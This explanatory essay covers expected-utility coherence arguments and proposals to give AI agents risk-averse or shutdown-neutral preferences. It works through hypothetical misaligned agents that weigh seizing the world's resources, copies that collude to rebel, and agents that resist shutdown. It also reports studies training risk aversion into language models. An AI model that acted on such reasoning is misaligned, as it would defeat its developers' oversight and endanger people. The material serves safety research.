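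Lanier and colleagues prove that, in the long run, a trader who knows only how often each price and each basket occurs can make as much per purchase as one who foresees every price and purchase. They also prove that the trader's profit equals the least the shopper could be overpaying, whatever their utility function. The shopper spends $20 with or without the trader, so the trader only collects money that the shopper was already wasting. The test is strict because it also counts some ordinary utility maximisers as wasteful if the value they place on money changes with how much they have left.

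AI agents may be easier to study than people. Anyone can put thousands of questions to a public model, and what they learn about one copy applies to the others. Bales notes that an adversary might also get hold of an agent's code. But an adversary could instead use lies, threats, economic power or better information, which is how people usually take advantage of each other, and satisfying the axioms does not protect an agent from any of these.

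### The cost of becoming coherent

Developers and competition both favour capable systems, and AI systems may help to build better ones. Bales accepts that these factors make exploitable preferences less likely, but he doubts that they will eliminate such preferences, because organisations under heavy competitive pressure still have them. For example, suppose that on a company board of three, Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Majority voting then gives the board cyclic preferences, yet many companies still decide by majority vote.

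Becoming coherent also takes work that an agent could put to other uses. For example, an agent might prevent larger losses by improving its understanding of financial markets than by removing violations of the axioms. And when an agent distinguishes many possible states of the world, maximising expected utility exactly takes more computation than any real system could perform. Approximations are feasible, but closer ones take more computation.

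The losses avoided may be small by comparison. In the Allais pump, the naive example agent pays $5,000 on every draw and another $5,000 on 11% of them, or $5,550 on average. That is about 0.4% of its original plan's average payout of $1.39 million. If the agent met a trader running this pump on one draw in a hundred, its average loss would be about $56 per draw.

An agent that designs its own successor might have a further reason not to make it coherent. Bales considers an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If it builds a successor without the preference for C over A, the successor might pay to exchange C for A, which the original agent would regard as paying for something worse.

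The example agent would have a similar reason not to hand over the Allais problem to an expected-utility maximiser with the same utilities. That successor would choose the risky plan, which the example agent would pay to avoid. The example agent would do better to build a successor that shares its attitude to risk and keeps to the safe plan. Resolute agents and agents that follow Petersen's rule also avoid sure losses, so pressure to avoid losses is not the same as pressure to maximise expected utility.

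A training process may favour expected-utility maximisers for reasons other than exploitation, such as simplicity. One participant in the online debate argued that anyone who can build a capable agent with preferential gaps can build an equally capable one with complete preferences, and that the latter is often simpler because it needs no extra rule. This argument is plausible.

In the end, Bales expects only that the threat of exploitation will push advanced AI agents towards expected-utility maximisation, mainly in situations they often face or where someone is likely to exploit them.

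### Does maximising expected utility predict anything?

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has argued that even if advanced AI agents did become expected-utility maximisers, we could infer nothing from this about how they will behave. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, restates his point with the example of a creature that only twitches on the ground. We can define a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever the creature in fact does in each situation and 0 to everything else, where a situation includes the whole history of the world so far. The creature then maximises expected utility perfectly, although it doesn't seem to have any goals and threatens nobody.

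The same method also applies to apparent victims of a money pump. Bales points out that an agent trading in a circle may value each thing most at the moment it buys it. This is a problem for the argument about exploitation, because the argument's conclusion depends on what counts as an outcome. The claim that capable agents maximise expected utility is substantial if outcomes are only prizes, but then some agents can avoid sure losses without maximising it. If outcomes can include whole histories, every agent maximises expected utility, so the claim rules nothing out.

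Wentworth's answer is to specify in advance which resources matter. Not every system uses money or energy efficiently, so we learn something if we discover that one does. Bales similarly thinks that the claim that AI agents will maximise expected utility is informative only if we know what kind of utility function they are likely to have. For example, an agent that gains 1 unit of utility for every chess game won, at any time and in any place, might seek resources to win more games. A chess program that considers only legal moves can play extremely well without seeking anything outside the game. We can't tell from coherence which of these agents developers will build.

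Grace accepts that any behaviour could be coherent but thinks Shah's argument misses two things. Coherence can still make some kinds of behaviour more likely than others. Also, an outsider may be able to explain an agent's behaviour as coherent even when the preferences that produce it conflict. Grace compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay there, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The second car will probably drive off once the couple settle their disagreement.

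In Grace's example, an AI assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades it to $7 to add morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It might have wanted exactly this series of purchases. But if it instead wants the user to have both a good membership and more money, and weighs these aims differently in each comparison, it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change. Its developers have a similar reason to change it, and more coherent assistants may outcompete it.

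Grace expects such changes to make agents more goal-directed. An agent that sometimes trades a red ball for ten blue ones and sometimes for fifteen is more likely to settle on a rate of twelve than to develop a taste for its past sequence of trades. It would then want much the same things as before and waste less in pursuing them. This answers Shah well if an agent's preferences exist apart from its behaviour. The answer less clearly applies to the example agent, whose attitude to risk is a stable preference about whole gambles. If that agent keeps to its plans, it has no internal conflict to resolve.

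Nobody knows how strong this pressure is. According to Grace's *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021), an agent will correct itself only if it can detect the inconsistency, stands to lose enough to make the problem a priority, treats the loss as a reason to become coherent, and can change its own preferences. Grace points out that people still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. But she adds that computers have quickly learned to do other things that took evolution just as long, so the human example may be a poor guide to how fast AI agents would change.

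## Which risk attitude should designers give an AI agent?

Developers can try to train an attitude to risk into an AI agent rather than wait for competition to shape it. In June 2026 Elliott Thornley and the philosopher William MacAskill, writing for the research organisation Forethought, proposed training agents to be risk-averse about their own resources, such as money and computing power. They intend this as a failsafe. Companies would still try to give an agent good aims, but if that failed, an agent that was risk-averse enough would be cheap to buy off.

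### Buying off a misaligned agent

Suppose an agent has an unintended goal, such as making paperclips, and thinks it has a 50% chance of seizing control of the world's resources. If it tries and fails, it gets nothing. Its developers offer it money to spend as it likes if it cooperates, and it thinks there is a 51% chance that they will keep their word. If its utility is linear in resources, it cooperates only if a 51% chance of getting what they offer is worth more than a 50% chance of getting everything, so they would have to offer it more than 98% of the world's resources.

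Now give the agent a CARA utility function with α = 0.01, so that u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w). This function never reaches 1, however large w is, so a 50% chance of any fortune is worth less than 0.5. The agent therefore cooperates if

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) ≥ 0.5

which means that e^(−0.01x) can be at most 0.01/0.51, or 1/51. So x must be at least 100 × ln 51, or about $393.18, which Thornley and MacAskill round up to $394. If the agent discounts future payments at 10% a year, a wage of about 10 cents a day is worth that much to it.

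More generally, if the agent thinks it has a chance p of being paid and a smaller chance s of taking over, the payment needed is (1/α) × ln(p/(p − s)).

| Chance of payment | Chance of successful takeover | Payment needed, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | $81 |
| 99% | 90% | $240 |
| 51% | 50% | $393 |
| 50.1% | 50% | $622 |
| 50% | 50% | No payment is certain to be enough |

The offer therefore fails if the agent trusts its own plan more than it trusts its developers. Thornley and MacAskill accept that this may be true of extremely powerful agents. They hope to make deals with weaker agents first, paying them to reveal their real goals and do safety research.

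The coefficient doesn't have to be exactly 0.01. With α = 0.000001, the payment rises to about $3.9 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which might still be less than a very capable agent's work is worth. But an agent can be too cautious. With α = 0.1, it would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success (utility 0.63) than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 (utility 0.51).

### Why choose an agent that maximises expected utility?

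The CARA agent demands only a small payment because its utility has an upper limit, not because it satisfies independence. The example agent, whose utility is linear in money, would demand 96% of whatever it could seize, and the square-root agent would demand the same share even though it maximises expected utility. But if the example agent kept r(p) = p² and had the CARA utility function, it would settle for about $325, less than the CARA agent demands. Thornley and MacAskill instead base their preference for CARA over rank-dependent utility on whether the attitude will last and how easily developers can train it.

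CARA agents satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, so Gustafsson's money pumps don't work on them. A rank-dependent agent might decide to change its attitude to risk if it noticed that it was paying for things it could have kept for free. This is a fair reason to avoid rank-dependent preferences, but it doesn't show that a CARA agent will keep its preferences. An agent with utility linear in money is also immune to money pumps, so a CARA agent could switch to linear utility without becoming less coherent.

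CARA agents are also unmoved by the long-run and many-copies arguments, as long as the gambles are independent. But choices between rebelling and cooperating may not be independent. Suppose ten copies of the agent care about each other's resources as much as their own. Each has a separate 10% chance of taking over, and all think there is a 51% chance that humans will honour their offers. A single copy would cooperate for $394. But if humans will pay either all the copies or none, cooperating leaves a 49% chance that no copy gets anything. If all ten rebel, the chance that they all fail is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. For a large enough prize, they would rather rebel together, however much the developers offer. To prevent this, the developers would have to raise the copies' trust in the offer above 65%.

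The remaining reason is that a CARA agent's choices don't depend on its wealth or on independent background risks, so it won't become bolder as its savings grow. Trainers can also tell which choice to reward without knowing how much the agent expects to earn later, or whether it counts other copies' money as its own. They would need to know these things to train the example agent. This is the most convincing of the three reasons because it doesn't rely on guesses about what an agent will conclude when it reflects on its preferences.

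Thornley and MacAskill think that CARA preferences would survive such reflection, although they concede that preferring a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe seems unwise. A more serious doubt is that the agent may want money only as a means to something else. If each dollar buys one more paperclip and the agent values every paperclip equally, it has no reason to be cautious with dollars. Thornley and MacAskill conjecture that training would change what such an agent ultimately wants, because it could otherwise be cautious only by misjudging what money can buy or acting against its own aims, and either would hurt its performance elsewhere in training. If they are wrong, the agent could abandon its caution after reflection without violating any axiom.

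### Useful work that involves risk

In an online discussion of the Forethought proposal, one critic objected that much of what people want from advanced AI requires taking risks to gain resources. An agent that helps run a company worth trillions of dollars can't be as cautious as the CARA agent. The critic also argued that developers who have to buy good work will get only as much quality as they can measure.

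Thornley and MacAskill answer that the agent would be cautious only with its own resources. Hedge fund traders are usually risk-averse about their own wealth, but their bonuses encourage them to take risks with the fund's money. Developers could do the same with a payment rule. Suppose they score the agent's work from 0 to 9 and pay it, in dollars,

100 × ln(1/(1 − 0.1 × score))

The agent earns $10.54 for a score of 1, $69.31 for a score of 5 and $230.26 for a score of 9. The payments grow faster than the scores, which exactly cancels the agent's diminishing marginal utility of money, so its utility is 0.1 times the score. The agent therefore prefers a 60% chance of scoring 9 to a certain score of 5, as a risk-neutral employer would want.

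Thornley and MacAskill suggest applying a rule of this kind throughout reinforcement learning, with the training reward as the score. Whatever earns the agent more reward on average would then give it more expected utility, so developers could train it to be capable and risk-averse at the same time. But an agent that ignored the payments and pursued reward would behave the same way, so developers couldn't tell from behaviour in training which kind of agent they had trained. The agent also learns nothing about risk from tasks with only two possible rewards, because maximising the chance of the higher one is best under every risk attitude. Thornley and MacAskill suggest letting the agent bet on its own success in such tasks.

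For work that nobody can yet evaluate, such as research on controlling later AI systems, they propose promising to pay once people can judge it. If that takes five years, the $394 becomes about $633. Delaying payment answers part of the critic's second point, but only for work whose quality eventually becomes clear.

Some evidence suggests that caution spreads beyond where developers want it. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 language models and found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty makes models more risk-averse in economic decisions, even without training them to be cautious with money. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score lowered its appetite for risk by 2% to 8%, and the added caution also affected its economic forecasts.

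### Rare disasters

CARA utility has an upper limit but no lower one. With α = 0.01, losing $2,000 has a utility of about −485 million, while no gain can have a utility above 1. The agent would therefore turn down a gamble with a one-in-100-million chance of that loss, however much it would win otherwise, because the possible loss lowers the gamble's expected utility by 4.85.

Constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) would be dangerous in an agent that aimed to maximise human welfare. Thornley and MacAskill warn that such an agent might disobey instructions that carried a tiny risk of a terrible future, or even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out something worse. They would instead combine CARA with the goal of following instructions within set rules. For an agent with that goal, the worst outcomes would be its own serious acts of disobedience.

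They also argue that fear of disaster wouldn't usually make a paid agent rebel. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe as bad for the agent as losing $2,000, and a successful takeover would prevent it. Rebelling cuts the risk to 10%, while cooperating leaves it at 20%. But if the agent cooperates and receives its $394, it can spend the money on reducing the damage slightly, which makes the catastrophe only about a fiftieth as bad in utility terms. A cooperating agent has a 49% chance of not being paid, so its chance of facing the catastrophe without the money is 49% of 20%, or 9.8%. The agent therefore still cooperates, though only just.

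### Would it be better to catch a reckless agent?

A commenter called Ryan argued in the Forethought discussion that developers may instead want agents to be risk-seeking. A risk-seeking agent might attempt a takeover while it was still weak and likely to fail, whereas a cautious agent might wait until it was likely to succeed. The failed attempt would persuade people that AI systems are dangerous.

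Thornley replied that relying on failed attempts means accepting a real chance that one succeeds, and that companies could explain away a failure as a malfunction. A cautious agent could provide evidence more safely. Anyone with access to it could give it money to donate to a particular charity and see whether it spent the money on something else. A reader of Forethought's newsletter also worried about losing such warnings, and received the reply that a paid confession would work as a warning without the damage.

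Ryan still thought a failed takeover would be much more persuasive than "complex evidence" from a deal. He added that a company might retrain any model that accepted a deal until it stopped accepting deals, which could favour models with worse motives. No utility function can solve that problem, because it depends on how companies would behave. On balance, Ryan would choose risk-averse agents over risk-neutral ones if developers could reliably produce them.

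### Can developers train this attitude?

Developers can safely train an agent on small gambles but not on real opportunities to take over the world. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested whether caution learned at low stakes carries over to astronomical ones, across 98 orders of magnitude. Before training, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chose the safe "cooperate" option in about 2% of the astronomical cases. The rates after training were:

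- about 70% when the model learned from worked examples of the right choice, with or without some examples in which several options were equally good
- 52% when it learned from pairs of better and worse answers
- 39% when the researchers instead adjusted its internal activity as it ran.

These changes are large, and Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in four other models. But a model that cooperates 70% of the time would have less than a 3% chance of cooperating in every one of ten independent choices. Zhang and colleagues say the method isn't yet reliable enough to be a failsafe.

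Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to make models risk-averse by describing a character instead of demonstrating choices. They wrote 12 short "constitutions" with statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". Each also specified CARA with α = 0.01. One copy of a model answered with the constitution in its prompt, and they trained another copy to respond the same way without it. The training questions covered 960 everyday decisions, none in the test's format.

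The table gives results, in percent, for the constitution that produced the most cooperation in each model. "Good gambles" is how often the model made the CARA agent's choice in a test for excessive caution. "Immediate reward" is how often it gave the short-sighted answer to questions about sooner and later rewards.

| Model | Cooperation, before → after | Good gambles, before → after | Immediate reward, before → after |
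|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44.3 → 53.7 | 59.5 → 55.0 | 55.4 → 67.5 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 9.7 → 85.6 | 79.0 → 75.8 | 24.6 → 27.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 18.7 → 39.3 | 68.0 → 63.0 | 32.9 → 77.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.8 → 90.5 | 82.0 → 61.5 | 7.1 → 36.1 |

All four models cooperated about 85% of the time or more with these constitutions in their prompts, but only the Gemma models came close to that rate after training. Gemma-4-31B, which cooperated most, also became too cautious. In a further test with 64 good gambles close to the CARA agent's point of indifference, it accepted all of them before training and rejected all of them afterwards.

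The model seems to have learned general caution rather than the CARA formula, and the main test does not easily distinguish the two. In one question, the model has $70,000 and must choose between a 14% chance of losing it all and a 22% chance with a much larger possible gain. With α = 0.01, the loss is so bad that the CARA agent picks the option less likely to lead to it, and a model can do the same without any utility function. A generally cautious model might still accept small payments, which is what the proposal mainly needs. But only agents that follow CARA closely get its advantages over other kinds of caution, such as immunity to money pumps.

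The stronger preference for immediate reward appeared on average in all four models. Some of it may come from the training method, because a constitution about an unrelated character, the keeper of a small town's mineral collection, also raised it in three of them. Risk aversion probably contributed too, since a risk-neutral constitution lowered it in three models. An impatient agent would demand more for deferred payment. If it discounted the future at 50% a year instead of 10%, a payment due in five years would have to rise from $633 to about $2,990. Developers could afford that, but an agent that cared only about the next few days would have no reason to do careful work for a reward years away.

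Character training wasn't clearly better than training on examples. Gemma-4-31B reached 89% cooperation after training on examples that included tied options, and it still made the right choice in 98.5% of the tests for excessive caution. The same training didn't increase cooperation in Qwen3.8-27B. The gambles in these tests were imaginary, so the results show the models' stated choices, not how they would act with real resources at stake.

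### Matching the user's attitude

An agent that invests or books travel for someone risks that person's money and time. If Buchak is right that rational people can differ in how they weigh security against gain, the agent has no neutral attitude to default to, and the user's own attitude is the natural choice. This is compatible with Thornley and MacAskill's proposal because that proposal covers only the agent's own resources.

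*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) presents a way to adjust a model's risk preferences to different users. Further training moved models towards a chosen target, but the effects of instructions and examples in the prompt mostly did not carry over to new questions. The targets included prospect theory, which describes people as weighting probabilities unevenly and judging results as gains or losses. An agent that learned to follow this theory closely could make the Allais choices on a user's behalf. A trader could then exploit the user through the agent, unless the agent evaluated the user's holdings as a whole and kept to its plans.

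Designers may not need a separate model for every user. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains one model that takes a desired level of CVaR as input, and it performs only slightly worse than models trained separately for each level. Working out which risk attitude a particular user would want is harder. Liu, Tang and colleagues, in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, found that models make reasonable choices for a described person in simple situations but do worse in complex ones.

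The agent's attitude to its own money can also affect its choices for others. Dhoot and colleagues wrote constitutions that required models to follow users' preferences when handling users' money. Even so, the share of cases in which Gemma-4-12B made the cautious CARA choice with a user's money rose from 23% before training to between 35% and 57% after, depending on the constitution. For Gemma-4-31B, the share barely changed.

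### Having no preference about shutdown

Thornley's other proposal, to give agents preferential gaps, aims to remove a motive for resisting shutdown instead of outweighing it. Suppose an agent will make three paperclips if its developers shut it down today and five if they wait a week. If its preferences are complete, it must prefer one of these outcomes or be indifferent. If it prefers one, it has a reason to interfere with the shutdown button. Indifference would not prevent this for long, because the agent would start to prefer the delay if it could make six paperclips by next week instead of five, and it might give up resources to get that delay.

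Slightly improving one option doesn't close a preferential gap, just as an extra dollar doesn't settle the choice between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. The agent could still prefer five paperclips to four when shutdown comes at the same time either way, so it would have a reason to work well. Since agents with preferential gaps can avoid money pumps, exploitability is a weak objection to this design.

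Unlike the payment proposal, this one doesn't depend on the agent trusting its developers. But the gap would have to persist through training that rewards finishing tasks, and an agent usually can't finish a task once someone has switched it off.

Designers could try to combine the two by giving an agent CARA preferences between gambles when the time of shutdown is fixed and no preference about the time itself. If the agent did come to care about the time, a daily wage would give it a reason to stay on, because the wage stops at shutdown. Designers could avoid this by paying the agent the same total regardless of when it is shut down.
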